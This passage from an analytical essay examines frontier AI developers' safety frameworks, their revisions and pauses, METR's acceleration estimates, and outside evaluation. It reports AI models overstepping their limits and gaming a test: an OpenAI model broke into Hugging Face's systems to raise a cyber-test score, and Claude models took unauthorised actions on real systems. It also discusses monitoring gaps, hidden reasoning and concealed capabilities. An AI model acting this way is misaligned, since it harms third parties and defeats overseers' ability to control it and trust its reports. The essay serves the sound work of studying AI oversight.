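| One of Anthropic's indicators in August, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | 23.6 |
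| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 22.8 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 33.6 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13.2 to 34.8 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 | 16.8 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 15.6 to 36 |

The main estimate is about five weeks of progress short of the threshold. Its uncertainty range spans more than fifteen months, so the measurement does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the 95% interval is roughly right, though, Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half.

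METR offers two explanations for the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would mean that the main estimate is too high.

The choice of baseline matters about as much as the statistics. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's baseline runs to October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, the baseline is too fast and 1.9 is too low. But if progress was faster for a shorter period before AI helped, and Anthropic counted that pace as sustained, the baseline is too slow and 1.9 is too high.

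The policy is also ambiguous about AI's share of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that it also compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase. AI then accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it the pace would be 1.18 times the old rate. Progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been this year without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18). For AI alone to double the pace, with the same share, the overall factor would have to reach almost 2.7, near the top of METR's interval.

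The looser reading is probably the intended one, since the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, while the strict reading requires it to account for all of it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, takes the looser reading and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A careful reader could take the strict reading and conclude that Anthropic probably has not. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because both readers can accept every number in the table.

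### The filing and the system card

Anthropic settled the question itself within a week of METR's report, in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the version filed on 26 October, it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the 2 November version, it added that this had already happened and also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

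On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It wrote that it based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

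The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's whole research effort, including models that do not exist yet. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This makes sense because, as the company said in the filing, much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time the test scores of finished models reveal a faster trend, the research that produced those models is over, and safeguards for it would come too late.

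In the threshold's most consequential use to date, Anthropic declared it met based on a forecast rather than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

A company about to sell shares could have both commercial and legal reasons to announce this. Faster research is a commercial advantage, so the news could attract investors as well as alarm them. The company could also be sued over a misleading prospectus, which gives it a strong reason not to leave out something its own staff believe. It may have published the statement more because of securities law than because of anything in the policy.

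Meeting the threshold also had less dramatic consequences than the word suggests. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this point to keep a complete record of critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic checks of its models' goals, and internal attacks on its own filters that find more weaknesses than all participants in its public reward scheme combined. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

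### Who exercises the judgement

These cases contradict the claim that measured thresholds replace judgement. Anthropic acted without a decisive test in biology and on the basis of a forecast in AI research. OpenAI's framework leaves a similar amount to people. In September 2026 the company designated its model Astra as Critical because it could carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's first framework, even this top grade would not have determined what happened to the model, because the leadership would still have had to judge whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

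The measurements were not only for show, since METR's study changed the views of many experts. Those who had relied on judgement alone had estimated too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by their surprise, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that research was speeding up. But outsiders had little reason to believe the companies until somebody had looked at the data.

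Measurements may become less useful for correcting people in this way. Two weeks after its study, METR published an assessment of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers most need reliable results for their most capable models, but those models are also the most likely to do well on every test a developer has.

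The developer makes nearly all the judgements that the tests leave open. Anthropic chose the tasks, decided what to do when it could not rule out a biological threat, and decided what "two years of progress" meant. It published "less than a factor of 2" when it privately thought that more than two was plausible, and three months later it declared the threshold met on forecasts that nobody outside the company could check. METR could challenge some of these decisions, but only because Anthropic had given it access. The cases that refute the judgement claim are therefore good evidence for the insider claim.

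Anthropic did not always use this discretion to its own advantage. It put costly filters in place for a danger it could not demonstrate, and it declared the research threshold met when METR's main estimate was still slightly below two. The August wording is the clearest example of a choice that favored the company. These decisions are too few to show a pattern, and none of them required the company to give up a major product for the sake of caution.

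A fixed score would have limited the discretion, but it could have produced a worse decision. If the policy had required a measured factor of two, Anthropic could have cited 1.9 and done nothing, although METR's interval extended to 2.8. A better rule would specify in advance how to handle uncertainty, for example by treating the threshold as met whenever an outside evaluator's 95% interval includes two. METR's figures would have met that condition without any forecast from Anthropic, and the company could not have avoided it by favoring the lower half of the range. The same rule for biology would have required the precaution of May 2025.

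Such a rule needs figures that outsiders can obtain regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three kinds: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee the AI agents on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. The first would help show how much of an acceleration is due to AI. None of the three measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, so someone could follow them all and still not know whether that pace had doubled.

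## What the revisions removed and what they added

Deciding in advance how to treat an uncertain test result helps only if the developer doesn't change the rule after seeing the result. All three companies can revise their frameworks, and Anthropic did so eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

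The table lists the main changes before 2026. "Weaker" means the company committed to less than before, and "stronger" means it committed to more, whether or not the change was sensible.

| Revision | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between full rounds of tests | Weaker |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Wider escape clause | Weaker |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Early signs of autonomous replication lead to more tests, and no longer directly to stronger safeguards | Weaker |
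| Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Stronger |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with criticism from staff and advice from outside experts | Stronger |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended level of security for each threshold | Stronger |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Statement that the company's own adoption may depend on what other developers do | Weaker |
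| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Stronger |
| Anthropic 2.1 | No more duty to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Weaker |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two risk levels instead of four | Neutral |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Clause on competitors | Weaker |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
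| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety reviews before large internal uses of models that can greatly speed up AI research | Stronger |

### Tests, insiders and the escape clause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. Version 2.0 extended this to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training, or sooner if effective computing power increased fourfold. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. That is plausible, and the one delay it had reported, of three days, did little harm. But doubling the time allowed after missing a deadline is still awkward for the company.

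Another change in version 2.0 was looser on paper but may have made Anthropic more careful. The company dropped its list of tests fixed in advance, along with the requirement that its board approve them. Instead, it had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. In May 2025, Anthropic could not make that case for biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, though the model might have passed a fixed list of tests.

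The escape clause changed more than anything else in version 2.0. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace its history in a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help to stop it. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster, so an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could qualify.

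Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 covers about a dozen changes, down to the definition of a safety level, but omits the escape clause. Its summary describes the new version as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who relied on the log would have concluded that the commitment was as firm as before.

The other two companies soon added similar reservations. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached more conditions than Google DeepMind did, saying it would first confirm that the risks had really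 changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. By the spring of 2025, none of the three frameworks contained a firm promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did.

The reduction in OpenAI's risk levels mattered less. The company dropped "low" and "medium", which had required little of it, and kept "High", for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for models that could open up new ones. It also stopped grading the risk that remained after safeguards were applied. It now has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard is vaguer than the old limit of medium, although OpenAI staff had to decide what counted as medium too.

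Anthropic revised its policy twice in 2025, each time just before it needed the rules it changed. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. In version 2.1 it withdrew the promise to define the tests for each next level in advance, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards a level. Less than two months later, Anthropic reached ASL-3. According to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

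Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders the security standard did not require Anthropic to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It also argued that a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

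This is a reasonable account of which danger is bigger, but the smaller one remains. A single employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving many people a model without safeguards. The timing also suggests that Anthropic could not yet have met the old standard with confidence, though the company gave no such reason.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed a promise made in earlier versions. Anthropic had promised to provide safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did, and to stop training or deployment if it could not provide them.

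The argument for the change is that society cares about the total risk from AI, and one company's restraint may not reduce it. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace. The developer that paused falls behind and loses much of its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the industry. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. This is a collective action problem, because everyone might prefer that all developers stop, but no developer gains by stopping alone.

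The argument assumes that the developer that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and that its position at the front does more good than the harm it causes by speeding up the race. Anthropic did not establish either claim, and each company is likely to believe both about itself. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation, before any competitor had forced it to.

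Williams and Freund report a further reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since it would then have had to provide very costly safeguards or stop. This could have misled everyone about the danger. Anthropic's conduct since then gives this some support. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, it committed itself to much less than it would have under version 2.2. That version tied dramatic acceleration of AI research to at least ASL-4 security, which meant protecting the model weights from theft by states. If Anthropic had been required to provide that protection, stop, or use the escape clause, it might have found the evidence that it had met the threshold less convincing.

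Anthropic now includes security that can withstand attacks by states only in its recommendations for the whole industry, as level four of the five that RAND defined. The same is true of protection against malicious insiders, whom version 2.2 had excluded from the threats covered at ASL-3. For AI that greatly speeds up research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to restrain even a developer's chief executive. It says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

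Anthropic's unilateral commitments mostly cover what it already does. For chemical and biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, so the only losses are in what it had promised for later. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even these more modest promises.

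They also point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. In that case, the old default would have required it to keep the strong safeguards, while the new one lets it keep the weaker ones.

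### What version 3.0 put in its place

Three commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic develops an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will match their safety and delay further work until it has. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

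The first two will rarely apply. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely, and the duty to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor is careless. The third is easier to trigger and may do more good.

Anthropic's main additions were the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will maintain the pressure that earlier launch requirements put on staff.

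By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on whether changing how it keeps users' data could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy in the sense that a company can start a project or write a report simply by deciding to. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work itself, which will be a better test.

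Risk Reports combine subjects that Anthropic had previously covered separately. Version 2.0 introduced separate reports on what a model could do and how well Anthropic had safeguarded it, and two weeks before version 3.0 the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that add significant risk, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and to record where its safeguards departed from what it had described last time.

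Anthropic also has to disclose more than before if it wants to go ahead because its competitors are just as dangerous. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it uses that comparison to justify going ahead, it must also describe what it knows about those models and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Version 2 required a similar admission only if Anthropic used the escape clause. The duty to make this admission, which could be embarrassing, now applies to every Risk Report.

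The revisions since February have been smaller and went both ways:

- **Version 3.1 (April, neutral):** Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and reworded the AI research threshold.
- **Version 3.2 (April, stronger):** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its powers over outside review.
- **Version 3.3 (May, mixed):** The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons now covers catastrophes on the scale of COVID-19, where before they had to be far worse. But the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, where before it only had to help significantly.
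- **Version 3.4 (July, mixed):** Anthropic must disclose in general terms when it has redacted a Risk Report. It can also show the unredacted version to fewer employees, and a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. When Anthropic removed this language, some people complained that it had broken its word, and others complained that it had made the commitment look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund partly agree with the second complaint. They say many people thought the commitment to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

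The defence that the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional is true of version 2, but it describes version 1.0 poorly, because that version's clause covered little short of a global emergency. Someone who joined Anthropic or defended it to legislators in 2023 was right to regard the pause as close to unconditional. A footnote in the October 2024 revision removed most of the promise's force. The complaint is stronger against that revision than against the one in February 2026, when Anthropic at least explained openly what it was giving up.

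Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done:

1. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused when its safeguards were not ready, and fallen behind.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause to go ahead. It would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures to compensate.

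They prefer the third. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and because a real pause could have alarmed governments into acting. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep.

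The comparison leaves out at least one option, which was to keep the commitment but make the escape clause harder to use. Version 3.0 requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on competitors' behaviour, and requires the company to publish the comparison. Anthropic could have attached both conditions to the old clause. A pause would have remained the default, and the company would have had to argue publicly for not pausing. This would have reduced, but not removed, the temptation that Williams and Freund worry about in their second option.

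Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals or board approval for the most capable models. They hope other companies will adopt Risk Reports and roadmaps too, but worry that some may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything.

### The pauses of 2026

Nine months after it gave up the pause commitment, Anthropic announced a pause. It was one of several that year, at two companies.

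| Pause | Occasion | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks, summer | One of its models broke into another company's systems | Not by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI stops work on Astra that lacks stricter security, 7 August | It could not rule out Critical cyber abilities | Yes |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run until 28 August | Both of the above | Unclear |
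| Anthropic stops some cyber tests and riskier training, summer | Its models took unauthorised actions online | Not by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November to January | It decided to raise its own standards | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Concern about AI improving itself | No |

The first pause came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI cut off research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning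 (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

The dates show that the Critical threshold did not cause this pause. By 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the break-in had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026), also dates the two-week pause from the break-in.

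The pause of Astra is different. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level and was therefore stopping any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and requires the company to halt development until it has specified them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

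This is the best example so far of a framework constraining a company. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, so it acted as if it had. By 18 August, a significant number of research jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the company did not stop all work on Astra, and 25 days after the first announcement it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

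For the largest training run, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra results, so it is hard to say which would have been enough on its own. OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and wrote that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

Anthropic's summer pause resembled OpenAI's first one. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported another. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic presented these steps as a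 response to the incidents, not as a requirement of its policy.

No incident prompted the delay that began in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He wrote that "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", the company put off the first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment.

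Anthropic thus did almost exactly what its old policy had promised when it stopped because its safeguards were not ready. The delay was voluntary, since its current policy did not require it. The company had declared the AI research threshold met that same month, but by Amodei's description of the race, it did not have the clear lead that would have required it to wait.

Amodei presented the company's other steps as voluntary too. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the 14-day wait as experimental and says it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

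So the only pause that clearly followed from a framework was OpenAI's on Astra. The others show that a company may stop without having promised to, which weakens the objection that expecting a pause was always unrealistic. But they are less useful to anyone who has to plan around these companies. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic can decide for itself what its higher standard is and when it has met it. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A commitment to pause would have provided some of that predictability.

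### Learning, or rewriting a rule when it binds

Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and a first attempt at a new kind of rule is bound to contain mistakes. Critics worry that a company will discover the mistakes in a rule just when the rule becomes hard to follow. The timing of the revisions fits that worry. Anthropic withdrew the duty to define further tests two months before it was due, excluded insider threats from the security standard a week before the standard took effect, and dropped the pause commitment two weeks after admitting that an important threshold was getting hard to rule out.

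Timing alone cannot show whether the companies were only learning from experience, because a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since companies that were only learning should have found some costly rules too lax as well as some too strict.

The companies seem to have learned from experience in revising their testing rules. Anthropic found that it could not measure the safety margin it had promised and that some of its fixed tests targeted the wrong thing. The burden of proof it adopted instead led it to install expensive filters. OpenAI also made a costly rule stricter when it changed its monitoring after the break-in. Anthropic's written commitments on security and on stopping mostly became weaker. It added demanding thresholds in 2024 and 2025, then in February 2026 turned most of what they would have required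 into recommendations. In return, it mainly added requirements about what it must examine and publish. On these commitments, the charge that a company rewrites its own rules when they constrain it is largely right, even though Anthropic gave serious reasons and later paused anyway.

A developer could answer the charge and still revise its policy as it learns. It could promise that stricter rules will take effect at once, but that weaker ones will apply only to models it has not yet started to train, or only after several months' public notice. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have excluded insiders from the threats its security standard covers, but not in time for the first model that had to meet the standard.

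Anthropic's version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's framework has been in its third major version since September 2025. OpenAI cleared Astra for release on 1 September 2026 under its April 2025 version, two weeks after announcing a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which OpenAI had imagined in 2023. The rewrite lets OpenAI change the rule on Critical models just after that rule first became a burden to it.

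## Who judges the safeguards

A company that can rewrite its own rules has even more freedom if it also decides whether it has followed them. Until recently the developers did both. In 2026 they began to let outsiders do some of the assessment. The insider claim fails only if someone the developer did not pick can overrule the developer, so it matters what these outsiders may see and publish, and whether they can stop anything.

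### What a company can report about itself

In October 2024 Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year under its policy. It had finished tests three days late, swapped autonomy tasks for others, left out prompting techniques, and used one set of tests that it had not designed to establish a safety margin.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. Anthropic had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report, and a company that cared only about appearances could have left them undisclosed. The disclosure is decent evidence that somebody at Anthropic was checking and that the company was willing to publish mildly embarrassing findings.

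It is much weaker evidence that the lapses were harmless, since Anthropic alone judged that. Anthropic also chose the remedies. In three of the four cases it mainly changed the policy, by lengthening the interval between tests, clarifying the wording about the tasks, and noting that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff did, by systematically tracking such gaps. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, though an independent assessor might have drawn a different lesson.

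A company also cannot report incidents it has not noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude got into real computer systems, which it had found by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not yet know about this incident when it published its February Risk Report on the dangers of that model.

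Preparing to show its records to METR led Anthropic to find what its own search had missed, without METR having to examine anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as those four.

By August 2026 Anthropic was disclosing more serious failures than those of 2024, including that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz describes several others in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one instance, agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let grading influence models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Mowshowitz finds the report candid, assuming that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst, which readers of the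 public version cannot check.

### When the policy requires an outsider

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. A highly capable model was one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The reviewer would assess, among other things, whether the redactions materially changed the report's conclusions.

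Anthropic decided whether each condition held and selected the reviewer. Williams and Freund concluded that, in the meantime, the company would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's defence was that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. However, someone at METR had earlier identified developers' reluctance to share access and information as the main obstacle. Williams and Freund add that even if Anthropic was right, a promise to work with organisations that do such reviews would have encouraged people to create them.

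Version 3.2, two months later, reduced Anthropic's control over both decisions, because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review that apply whether or not the two conditions hold. This is an improvement over letting management choose alone. But the Trust only approves a reviewer that the company has selected, so even if the Trust is demanding, the reviewer is not publicly appointed.

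Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes about two pages in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The review seems to carry little formal weight, since it comes after the overall risk rating and is not one of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument. This is sensible, because a model with hidden bad intentions would have reason to endorse a reassuring assessment, so Claude's approval is weak evidence that the assessment is right. Its criticisms can still be useful, because staff can check whether an argument is flawed without trusting whoever pointed out the flaw.

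### What METR made of the misalignment assessment

METR reviewed the same part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and call their review "relatively lightweight".

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web points out that its rating in February was very low. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could conceal. It also thought it very unlikely that a model was severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing. It based this second judgment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, its knowledge of how it had trained these models, and its tests of them. It expected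 its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most kinds of catastrophe if a model did misbehave, but was less confident about a model with pervasive, undetected misalignment.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

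A fire inspector might likewise call a building safe because it is nearly empty, despite having a low opinion of its fire escapes. The inspector would be right that day, but the judgment would offer little assurance about the next year. If METR is right, the risk will stay low only until the models become more capable, and Anthropic's business is to make them more capable. Anthropic also lists, as a limitation of its assessment, that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

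METR's May and November reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research followed much the same pattern. The first had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards and published an updated review that anticipated the changes.

In three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or its reading of the evidence but accepted that the risk was low. To METR's credit, it was willing to disagree in public. But nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was too high. After an earlier review, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

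### What evaluators may see and publish

METR wrote its October review under its old terms of access. In September, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic and other developers pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give METR such access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic requires evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

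Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI announced its own pilot a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which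 studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms vary considerably.

| Assessment | What the evaluators see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | The internal Risk Report only | Any part of the review, or all of it |
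| METR at Anthropic, November study | The private Risk Report, extensive internal data, interviews with staff | Any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not formally confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

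Anthropic had more power over what METR could say in October than in November, but did not use it. METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

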